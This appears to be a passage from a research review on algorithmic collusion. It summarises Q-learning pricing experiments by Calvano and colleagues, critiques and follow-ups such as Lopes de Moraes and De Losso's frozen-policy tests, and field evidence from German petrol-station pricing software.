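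Suppose each player gets 0.8 from mutual cooperation and 0.5 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the partner gets 0. If a defector faces a grim-trigger player after mutual cooperation, the defector would gain 0.1 by cooperating when the discount factor is 1/2, and 5.5 when it is 0.95. The grim-trigger player would gain 0.5 by defecting in both cases. If the players' initial preferences are spread evenly over their range and random actions are rare, the players settle on cooperation with probability 0.10 in the first case and about 0.95 in the second. Gradual adaptation thus favours the equilibrium that offers the larger gain to a player who switches to it, whether or not that equilibrium is cooperative.

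Over all starting points, immediate switching leads to the cooperative equilibrium a quarter of the time. With gradual switching, the share can be anywhere from 1/16 to 3/4. For the payoffs above, Martucci and colleagues show that this share lies between 34% and 69% when the players are very patient and rarely act at random. They confirmed the bounds with 2,000 simulated runs per setting, but the simulated players knew their exact Q-values. It is unknown how noise from finite phases changes these shares.

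### Q-learners that set prices

The best-known experiments on this question use Q-learning to set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states. Each firm runs ordinary Q-learning on its own profits, with a discount factor of 0.95, and explores less over time. Because firms can react to past prices, the game has equilibria with high prices as well as the competitive one.

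Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither firm's best action had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the grid. The firms then earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, both firms were playing best responses in about half of the sessions. In the other sessions, the firms lost very little by not doing so.

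Three further checks supported a strategic explanation. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%, of which up to 12 points could come from the coarse price grid. Firms that could not remember past prices also earned little extra profit. When the experimenters forced one firm to cut its price for one period, the other firm cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. Calvano and colleagues interpret this response as punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

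In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and then froze their policies. Prices were again high, on average two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, and the firms again reacted to a forced price cut. But in 960 pairs, the other firm also cut its price after a forced increase to the monopoly level, which would not need punishing. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting state, so their return after a cut is weak evidence of why the firms charge high prices.

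Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed each firm's best response to its partner's frozen policy. The single-period cut used in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one firm could gain by deviating. This is hard to reconcile with the many equilibria in the original sessions, which they do not dispute. Their main runs lasted two million periods and restarted play every 10,000, whereas the original sessions ran without restarts until the policies were stable.

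The firms' coordination also depends on whom they learned with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen firms from different runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop, from 85% to about 20% of the extra profit, before their firms relearned. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that prices also become competitive when firms explore low prices more often. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), two Q-learners update at random times and collude more when their updates coincide more often.

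Whether real firms could learn this way depends on how quickly they would learn. Petrol stations in Germany change prices about once an hour on average, and at that pace 850,000 periods take 97 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced actor-critic method learns collusive prices much faster, and that both firms are then best-responding, but only in some runs. Field data from the same market are also consistent with firms learning to collude. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in local duopolies after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern could come from punishment or from the pair-specific habits in the frozen policies, since both would raise margins only when both stations use the software.
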